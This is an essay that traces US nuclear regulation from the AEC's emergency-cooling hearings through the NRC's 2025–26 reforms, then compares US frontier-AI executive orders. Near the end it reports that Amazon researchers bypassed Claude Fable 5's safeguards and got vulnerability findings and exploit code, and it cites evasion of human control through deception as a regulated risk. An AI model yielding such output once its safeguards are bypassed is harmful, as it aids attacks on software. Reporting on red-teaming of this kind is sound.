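The hearing began in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 January 1972 and ended on 25 July 1973, with sessions taking up about six months of that period. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, it produced 20,000 pages of transcript and about as many pages of written documents. AEC employees made up the hearing board. The parties were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, which the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) served as technical adviser. Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall were leading members of the UCS, so their account is partisan. But they had good reason to call the hearing a watershed, because the AEC had never before let the public examine how it made its safety policy.

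The UCS questioned the AEC's specialists under oath at the hearings. Rosen and a colleague, Robert Colmar, testified that the calculations were too uncertain to support the interim criteria. Researchers from Oak Ridge repeated their doubts, this time in public. A manager at the company that ran the Idaho tests said that Shaw's division had discouraged open discussion of safety problems. This testimony was more damaging than the UCS's own reports because these witnesses had done the work on which the AEC based its claims.

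The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was more guarded. It maintained in a letter to Schlesinger, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should receive its advice only in written reports expressing a consensus. Members might well have spoken less freely in private if they had expected to be cross-examined later. But experts were divided on emergency cooling, and consensus reports would have hidden their disagreements, which the hearing most needed to learn about.

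Critics argued that the AEC could not lawfully license plants until somebody had developed a cooling system able to control this kind of accident (Environmental Law Reporter 1973). Ralph Nader and others also petitioned the agency to shut down operating plants. The AEC refused. It pointed out that none of the experts the petitioners relied on supported a shutdown (quoted in D.C. Circuit 1975). That was a fair point, and consistent with what Rosen had said at O'Hare. An expert could think that the AEC had not proved its case and still think an accident unlikely enough to keep plants running while researchers gathered more evidence.

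A later, independent year-long study by the American Physical Society found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, according to *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (F.A.S. Public Interest Report, 1975). But the study group also recommended a "greatly expanded" research programme, according to the summary in Physics Today. The study therefore supported the AEC's confidence in the plants more than its decision to economise on the research that was supposed to justify that confidence.

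### The final limits

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff changed its position during the hearing. Its *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff*, dated 16 April 1973, proposed lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and adding a separate limit on oxidation, the reaction that makes cladding brittle. The commissioners announced the final criteria in December 1973.

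| Calculated result after a pipe break | Interim limit, 1971 | Final limit, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any one point on the cladding | No numerical limit | 17 per cent of its original thickness |
| Reaction across the whole core | 1 per cent of the cladding | Hydrogen equal to 1 per cent of the cladding reacting |

The 17 per cent limit applies to the worst spot on a single tube, alongside the 1 per cent limit, which applies to the core as a whole. The oxidation limit dealt with a weakness that the Oak Ridge tests had exposed in the interim criteria. Cladding can become brittle at a lower temperature if it stays hot for long enough, so a limit on temperature alone does not prevent it from shattering. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis evolution* (2026) describes both limits as stand-ins for the real aim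 of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool.

The hearing improved the rule, and the 2,200°F limit is still in force under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. Experiments done after the hearing revealed other ways in which cladding can become brittle during such an accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed revising the rule to account for them.

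### How much credit the AEC deserves

These events are evidence that a dual mandate does not always produce weak rules. The AEC paid for the tests that gave the unfavorable results. Its staff then recommended stricter limits, and its commissioners adopted them after hearings whose public record was full of criticism of the agency.

But the AEC did little of this until outsiders pushed it. It opened the rulemaking only after the press had exposed the Idaho results and opponents had begun using them in licensing cases. The UCS's first report contained no new technical information, according to Walker, but the UCS made the AEC's own findings hard to ignore. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) found the same pattern in other disputes over technology, such as pesticides and missile defence, where scientists who spoke publicly had much more influence than those who advised officials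 in confidence.

The hearing also helped the AEC promote nuclear power, because a general rule would let it settle the question of emergency cooling once instead of arguing about it at every plant. An agency that cared only about getting reactors built might therefore have held the same hearing and accepted slightly stricter limits in exchange for faster licensing. So the final rule is weak evidence about whether the AEC put safety or promotion first.

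The research budget is better evidence of a conflict. When money was short, the commissioners put funding for the breeder, a future reactor, ahead of safety research on reactors already under construction, and the regulators had no power to overrule them. A separate regulator would not have had a breeder to pay for, but it might still have been short of evidence. The Bureau of the Budget was sceptical of safety research whoever ran it, and a regulator without its own research money would have had to ask the developers for tests.

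The AEC had the power to fix this part of the problem without a new law. In May 1973, sixteen months into the hearing, Schlesinger's successor, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw's division to a new one. Shaw resigned soon afterwards.

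## The 1974 split and the regulator that followed

On 29 June 1973, a few weeks after Ray moved safety research out of Shaw's division, President Nixon proposed breaking up the AEC. An Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would take over the AEC's laboratories and development work, along with most federal research on non-nuclear energy. A five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would take over licensing.

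Two years earlier, in 1971, Nixon had instead asked Congress for a Department of Natural Resources, which would have controlled policy and funding for the AEC's research but left the agency itself in place, with both of its duties. Congress did not act on the request. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the later bill, attributes the change of plan to a growing interest in energy research. The White House now wanted the AEC's laboratories as the core of a single research agency, and reactor licensing did not fit well in an agency meant to study coal and solar energy as well as nuclear power.

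The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 turned an energy shortage into a crisis. In a television address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to deal with ERDA and the new regulator at once and leave his more controversial plan for an energy department until later. Chet Holifield, who had called for a separate regulator in 1956, sponsored the bill in the House, which passed it by 355 votes to 25 on 19 December, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 525*. The Senate took longer and made more changes to the bill. The House approved the final version by 372 votes to 1 on 9 October 1974, according to Voteview, and President Ford signed it two days later.

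### Three motives

Wellock and Boyle, historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, wrote the first detailed account of how the Act passed. In an interview with the Department of Energy (2025), Boyle said that several factors had brought down the AEC and that its successors had to get through "a series of related crises". The papers that reached Ford are consistent with that account. A budget office memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) lists the bill's three main purposes as putting energy research in one agency, separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, "a reform long sought by many groups", and setting up a council to coordinate energy policy. Ford's draft signing statement follows similar priorities, listing ERDA's research missions at length before turning to the NRC's duties.

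The energy crisis therefore explains the timing better than the AEC's conflict of interest does. Critics had complained about that conflict for seventeen years without getting a separate regulator, and Nixon's 1971 plan would have kept it in place. But the conflict influenced what Congress passed. Congress found in the Act that separating licensing from the AEC's other work was "in the public interest", and the Senate committee described the split as a response to growing criticism.

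Supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator, because they hoped it would license plants faster. Walker and Wellock write that Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. The AEC expected the country to go from 43 reactors to 1,000 by the end of the century. Opponents had repeatedly used the AEC's dual mandate against it in licensing cases, and a regulator that didn't also promote nuclear power would be harder to attack. People could therefore support the split either to restrain the industry or to help it grow, which largely explains the vote of 372 to 1.

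Resistance was weak by then. The AEC recommended that Ford sign the bill, and Ray had testified for it. Environmental groups mostly supported it too, though they feared that nuclear power would dominate ERDA and asked for a stronger regulator. The Joint Committee, which had long protected the AEC, was the most likely opponent, but it was losing influence. James Katz's 1984 history of energy policy, quoted by Atomic Insights, describes four groups that Congress had to satisfy: the nuclear establishment, people who wanted central planning of energy research, opponents of nuclear power, and backers of rival fuels.

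Rod Adams, who writes Atomic Insights and runs a fund that invests in nuclear companies, goes further and argues that fossil-fuel interests helped engineer the split to slow nuclear power. Katz's account shows that backers of coal and oil wanted a share of the research money, but not that they wanted a tougher safety regulator. Adams also assumes, without citing any record, that the groups met to work out a deal.

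### What each agency received

The Nixon administration's draft bill would have only weakly separated regulation from reactor development. The AEC's existing commissioners would have run the new regulator without new Senate confirmation. The AEC's regulatory division would have stayed as it was, and safety research would still have depended on the agency that developed reactors.

The Senate committee called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees. In the 1974 budget it received $54 million, 14 per cent of the AEC's planned spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors. Its share had risen from under 4 per cent in 1969, but the committee still thought the division too weak to leave as it was.

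The senators required confirmation for every commissioner. They replaced the single director of regulation with three directors, each with direct access to the commissioners, and they gave the regulator its own research office. They also added penalties for company officers who failed to report dangerous defects. The final Act kept the three-part structure, with offices for reactors, nuclear materials and research.

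| | NRC | ERDA |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Licensing and inspecting reactors and nuclear materials; safety research | Reactor development, weapons, uranium enrichment and the national laboratories; research on coal, solar and other energy |
| Planned staff | About 1,900 | 7,124 |
| Funding for 1975 | About $140 million | $4,193 million |

The research office addressed the problem that the cooling hearings had exposed by letting regulators commission experiments without asking the people who were building the breeder. But its independence was limited. Only 54 people managed the AEC's reactor safety research, and outside contractors did the actual work, mostly in laboratories that now belonged to the promoter, ERDA. The senators guaranteed the regulator access to those laboratories.

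After the split, a demonstration breeder supplying a utility would need a licence from an agency that had no stake in it.

Promotion of nuclear power did not shrink after the split. About 90 per cent of ERDA's money came with programmes from the AEC, and the breeder reactor programme alone was due to receive $473 million in 1975, more than three times the NRC's entire budget. The senators tried to protect other kinds of energy, for instance by writing into the bill that no technology should have "unwarranted priority". ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977, after less than three years.

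Nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory division. They brought the AEC's rules, its pending applications and its way of working. William Anders, the first chairman, had been an AEC commissioner. This continuity helped because few people outside the AEC knew how to review a reactor, and some of those who moved had fought the development division over safety. But the Act could not ensure that people who had spent years getting plants licensed would see the job differently under a new employer.

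### Three Mile Island

The NRC was four years old when it faced its worst accident. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second unit of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose water. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow back. About half of the core melted, although the plant released little dangerous radiation.

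The AEC's hearings on emergency cooling had concentrated on large pipe breaks. At Three Mile Island, the leak was small and the emergency cooling system worked, but operators reduced its flow.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* notes that one purpose of the 1974 Act was to separate the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power. It quotes a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived, that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and that it had been too busy licensing plants to give overall safety top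 priority.

They also described how the NRC labelled a safety problem "generic" when it affected several plants, which allowed it to finish licensing an individual plant without solving the problem. The label had a legitimate purpose, since it made little sense to argue about the same valve or cable at every plant in the country. But it also let the NRC approve plants first and settle safety questions later, much as the AEC had done with the Fermi reactor.

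The NRC's standards for operators were another weakness. Time's *Energy* reported that the plant's training programme had met them, but that the commission judged them "shallow" and inadequate for responding to the accident.

The NRC also had a warning. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power, so little harm followed. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to interest his superiors in the incident. He finally got a hearing from two commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

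It is harder to say how much of this was promotion. The remark about nurturing an industry was one commissioner's opinion. An agency with a long queue of applications can become absorbed in licensing because of the workload, and a large organisation can ignore an inspector without anyone wanting to protect a company. Still, the investigators had access to the NRC's staff and files, and they saw attitudes as the main obstacle. They wanted fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and practices and, "above all", in attitudes. Separation had removed the NRC's legal duty to promote nuclear power and its need to compete with the breeder reactor for money, but it had done much less to change what the staff considered good work.

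The Kemeny Commission wanted to abolish the NRC's five-member leadership and make the NRC an executive branch agency, as Bowdoin College's *President Carter’s Measured Response* recounts. Carter replaced the chairman and gave the post more power, but he kept the five commissioners. The commission's proposal would have made it clearer who was in charge, but it would also have given presidents more influence over the regulator, whether they wanted more reactors or fewer.

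According to NRC historians, the agency paid much more attention after the Three Mile Island accident to operator training, the way people and machines work together, emergency planning, plants' operating records, and small failures that could grow into severe accidents. No American power reactor has had as serious an accident since. The regulator and the companies both deserve part of the credit. The companies had learned that a few hours of mistakes could destroy a plant worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and later in 1979 they set up their own body to inspect one another's plants.

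### The complaint that a safety regulator only says no

Kemeny's investigators thought that the NRC was too keen to license plants. Many supporters of nuclear power have since made the opposite complaint. Adams argues that the split left the country with a regulator that is allowed to consider only the dangers of nuclear power, and not the dangers of having too little electricity or of burning coal in old plants because nobody built a reactor. An official will face an inquiry if a plant they approved melts down, but not if a utility decides not to build one.

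That argument has some basis in law. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may do so for safety measures beyond that level. Jack Devanney makes a much harsher version of the complaint in *TMI Lessons*, arguing that the NRC has to spread fear to survive. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's early years, when the Kemeny Commission found it preoccupied with licensing plants.

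The timing also counts against the idea that the split stalled nuclear power. American utilities ordered around forty reactors in 1973, fewer than thirty in 1974 and four in 1975. Most of that fall came too early for the NRC to have caused it, and utilities began cancelling and postponing plants in 1974, while the AEC was still in charge. Demand for electricity, which had grown by about 7 per cent a year for decades, stopped growing that year after the oil shock. Interest rates and construction costs were also rising, and a reactor is expensive to finance because its owner spends billions before selling any power.

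The NRC licensed reactors that utilities wanted to finish, and the number of operating reactors roughly doubled between 1975 and 1990. Between 2012 and 2018, it licensed fourteen new reactors, one of them at the Fermi site in Michigan. Two of the fourteen, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, according to the NRC. Both were years late and far over budget. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, stopped construction in 2017 after spending billions. The owners of the other ten never started building.

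Critics can partly answer this by pointing out that safety rules added to the cost of plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to half-built reactors while interest on their loans accumulated. The Vogtle licence took nearly four years. A company that expects a slow and expensive review may never apply, so it would not appear in any count of refusals. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, which gives it little financial reason to hurry.

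The evidence supports a narrower complaint than the one Adams makes. A regulator with no duty to count the benefits of nuclear power probably made reactors slower to build and more expensive than necessary, but the market had collapsed before the NRC opened. The NRC was also never free to ignore complaints from the industry. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it changed its approach. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues call the 1990s the agency's "near-death experience" in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. Separation stopped ministers and commissioners from trading safety against a development budget inside one agency, but Congress could still make that trade from outside.

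### The ADVANCE Act

Congress began to use that power more systematically in 2019. A law passed that year changed the NRC's fees, set performance measures and required a licensing framework suited to new types of reactor. The ADVANCE Act, which passed with support from both parties and was signed by President Biden in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing and regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

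The wording recalls the 1954 law, which told the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation on demonstration reactors. Unlike the AEC, however, the NRC has no reactors to develop and no subsidies to hand out. NRC staff say the Act leaves the core mission of protecting public health and safety in place. But the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* describes it as a shift, with Congress directing the agency to "facilitate the deployment" of civilian nuclear technology while keeping its commitment to safety.

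Both descriptions are fair. Few people would object to telling a regulator not to limit something unnecessarily, since that only means avoiding waste, but telling it to facilitate deployment gives it a second aim. By April 2026, the standard description attached to NRC press releases included the deployment of nuclear power "for the benefit of society" (NRC, 2026). In the terms used here, that is promotional drift in the agency's mandate, though the drift is mild and openly debated, and elected politicians from both parties chose it.

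### The 2025 executive order

President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. He argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without properly weighing the harm its caution caused. He wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050 and named artificial intelligence among the energy-intensive industries it could supply.

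The order requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within 12 months on any application to keep an existing one running. It also directs the agency to rewrite its rules. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months to finish them, making the final deadline 23 November 2026.

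Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The 1974 Act lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office as grounds for removing a commissioner. However the courts rule on such protections, the remaining commissioners could see that they might be dismissed without any finding that they had performed badly.

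Another 2025 order extended White House review of new regulations to independent agencies, including the NRC. Many senior staff also left. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, called the number of senior vacancies in 2025 unprecedented. But by early 2026 the commission again had five members and had filled important posts. During the October 2025 government shutdown, the NRC halted normal operations but continued work critical to health and safety and work on the executive order, which gave a small indication of its priorities.

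### What the NRC has changed

The first results were modest. In November 2025 the NRC dropped what it called a "discrete number" of procedural rules that it considered redundant or inconsistent with the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). A second change, made under a separate order on deregulation, may have a larger effect. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) reports that several existing regulations will expire automatically on 8 January 2027, subject to conditions.

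In the spring of 2026 the NRC shortened its environmental reviews, and its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects to a plant. The agency also finished the licensing framework for new types of reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, officials expect the framework to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying.

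The NRC missed the nine-month deadline for much of the main rewrite. In July 2026 it issued a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described as possibly its most consequential in a generation. On 11 September it proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* called this the latest step in carrying out an order to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December.

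Three changes that the NRC did adopt that autumn affect arrangements dating from the AEC's troubles.

On 22 October the NRC finished the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Companies may now support an application with analyses and test results from reactors sponsored by the Energy Department or the military. They must point out any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC still judges the commercial plant for itself, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It makes sense to use data from working reactors, but the regulator will now rely more on evidence from departments that want the reactors to succeed. The 1974 senators had given it a research office so that it could check such evidence. How well the rule works will depend on whether the NRC keeps enough experts to find faults in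 a sponsor's tests.

On 30 October the NRC set timetables for contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application. Most should take about a year and the simplest about six months, whereas earlier hearings often took several years. Hearings will also begin as soon as the NRC accepts an objection as worth hearing, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rule preserves public participation and shows how the NRC is "enabling the safe and secure deployment and expansion of nuclear technologies".

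An earlier start could help opponents by letting them be heard before the staff had settled on an answer, but it could also hurt them because they would have to argue before they could read the staff's full findings. The new timetables would not have applied to the hearing on emergency cooling, which dealt with a general rule rather than a single plant, but they do leave less time for the kind of questioning that made that hearing useful.

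The third change concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose letter about the Fermi reactor the AEC had tried to keep confidential in 1956. Trump's order told the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and focus it on questions that were "truly novel or noteworthy". In the spring the NRC listed the planned rule as a "rescission" of the committee's functions. When it announced the rule on 12 November, it said the change would focus the committee's expertise where it was most valuable. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

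Halnon's support is some evidence that the committee had been spending time on routine matters. Its members are part-time experts, and a standard licence renewal may not need them. However, the rule requires someone to decide in advance which questions are novel, and that person could miss a detail as small as the loose plate in the Fermi reactor. The public can comment until 17 December (Gayed, 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*).

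Supporters of the reforms can point to results. On the order's first anniversary, the NRC (2026) announced a series of "licensing firsts" and described itself as built for speed "without sacrificing safety". Longstreth and colleagues agree that the reforms are making the agency more efficient, but warn that badly targeted changes could damage public confidence and the NRC's independence, both of which they consider essential to the lasting growth of nuclear power. This was also one of the arguments for creating the NRC in 1974, and many who made it wanted more reactors.

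It is too early to know whether any of this has made reactors less safe. Few plants have gone through the new procedures, and serious accidents are so rare that a somewhat weaker regulator could look fine for decades. The 1974 separation is still intact, since the NRC builds nothing and the Energy Department licenses no commercial plants. But the NRC's aims have moved back towards promotion, and the president has more control over its rules and members than at any time since it opened. Congress took promotion away from the nuclear regulator only after two decades of argument and an oil crisis, but a law with broad support and an executive order a year later were enough to return some of it.

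## The rescission of Executive Order 14110 and what replaced it

Congress created the NRC by statute, so a president who wants a different kind of regulator has to work around the law. The first federal rules for frontier AI lacked that protection because President Biden created them by Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

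An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can tell them how to use powers Congress already granted, but it cannot give them new powers over private companies. Most of Biden's order therefore dealt with what the government would study, publish or fund, and only a small part imposed duties on AI developers.

### What developers had to report

That part, section 4.2, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological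 or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

A company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and what it had done in response. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

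Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. No publicly known model had crossed that threshold when Biden signed the order. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. But a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when it can't yet test what the model can do.

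Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. He used only the power to demand information. Developers had to report their test results, but no model had to pass a test. Unlike the AEC, which could refuse a utility a permit, Commerce had no power under section 4.2 to block or delay a release.

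### Guidance and promotion

The rest of the order gave agencies a long list of tasks, many with deadlines. NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidelines on testing AI and developing it securely. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and the Treasury had to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. Companies could ignore most of what the agencies produced. Biden asked officials to consider making some of the guidance mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power grids, but that would have needed further rules.

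He also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who rented their machines to train large models. He relied on a different law for this, which covers economic emergencies.

To promote AI, Section 5 called for faster visas for AI experts, a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power and data, at least four new national research institutes, and training for 500 new scientists by 2025. It also called on agencies to help small companies compete and to clarify how patent law treated inventions made with AI. The patent office is part of the Commerce Department, which was also supposed to collect the safety reports. The 2023 order therefore gave Commerce a mild form of dual mandate, though it didn't require the department to choose between a developer's launch date and public safety.

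By January 2025 the agencies had finished much of the guidance and some of the work to promote AI. The pilot program for researchers had opened in January 2024, and NIST had published its main guidelines on generative AI that July. The agencies had made less progress on the binding requirements. Biden's officials announced in early 2024 that they had used the Defense Production Act to require reports, and in September Commerce proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting. Commerce never finalized that rule or the one for cloud companies.

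### The revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, as item "ggg" in a long list of cancelled Biden measures, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack. The list included no reason specific to AI, but he gave one three days later in Executive Order 14179. According to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the United States needed AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead. The new policy, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security.

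Trump later objected to Biden's order more bluntly, calling it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed at state AI laws.

The January order required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden, and agencies were then to suspend or change only what conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). It also required an action plan within 180 days.

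The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the AI Race*, on 23 July 2025. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a programme of deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls aimed at American domination of the technology. But the plan kept some safety work, backing research into how models reach their answers and how people can control them, and asking the Commerce Department's testing body to examine frontier models for national security risks. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guide to AI risk. These measures are closer to narrowing safety work to security than to dropping it altogether, although the plan as a whole plainly promoted AI.

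The reporting duty lapsed because it had rested on the order, and Commerce had not finished the rule that might have kept it in force. From then until 2026, no federal rule required developers to tell the government they were training a powerful new model, although some states were writing their own reporting laws. The non-binding parts of Biden's programme generally lasted longer. NIST's guidelines, the researchers' pilot scheme and the testing body all survived, though the testing body was renamed. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but still required agencies to manage the risks of high-impact uses.

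### The draft that Trump would not sign

The administration began to change course in the spring of 2026. On 5 May, Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from prioritizing rapid innovation in order to beat China. Officials were also drafting an executive order on reviewing models before release, and some had publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines.

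The draft was much weaker than that comparison suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* found that the May text, like the final one, made the review voluntary and ruled out licensing, although The Next Web described the draft as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing. The draft did contain a longer review. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

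Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but pulled out, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. According to Newsday, Trump said he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. This resembles the AEC commissioners' fear in the 1950s that too much regulation would destroy the new nuclear power industry, although the review in Trump's draft was voluntary for companies.

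### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) opens with a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". Most of the order concerns protecting government and private computer systems from attack. Under Section 3, which covers new models, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they pass it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences.

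Several news reports described this period as 30 days before public release. In the text, it ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

| | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that bring a model within its terms | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, published | Hacking ability, classified |
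| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Legal force over developers | Defense Production Act | None |
| Who runs it | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting Commerce and others |
| Licensing | Not created and not ruled out | Expressly ruled out |
| Bias, privacy, fraud and jobs | Covered at length | Not covered |
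| Promotion | Visas, research computing, training, help for small firms | AI-based defences for agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities |

The June order is weaker in almost every row. It is also an unusually clear case of narrowing to security, because it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Trump did ask for more than Biden in one respect. The 2026 framework lets officials test a model themselves if the company agrees, whereas under the 2023 duty the government received a company's account of its own tests.

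Journalists disagreed about whether the order continued the administration's light-touch approach. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) said it did, while Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported a shift away from it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) offers the most useful reading, which is that the scheme is voluntary in form but builds a good deal of government machinery. An administration with classified benchmarks and a review period already in place could make them compulsory more easily than one starting from nothing.

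The White House presented the order as the opposite of Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promised that officials would work "hand-in-hand" with industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later wrote that it had already worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach.

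### Two models withdrawn

Ten days after the signing, Anthropic had to take its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either one. It had released them on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

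Export controls normally stop goods or technical knowledge from leaving the country. This directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not give details of the security concern.

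The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing body, then called CAISI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

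Anthropic trained a new filter and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use for defending systems. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

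*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions the government attached to lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

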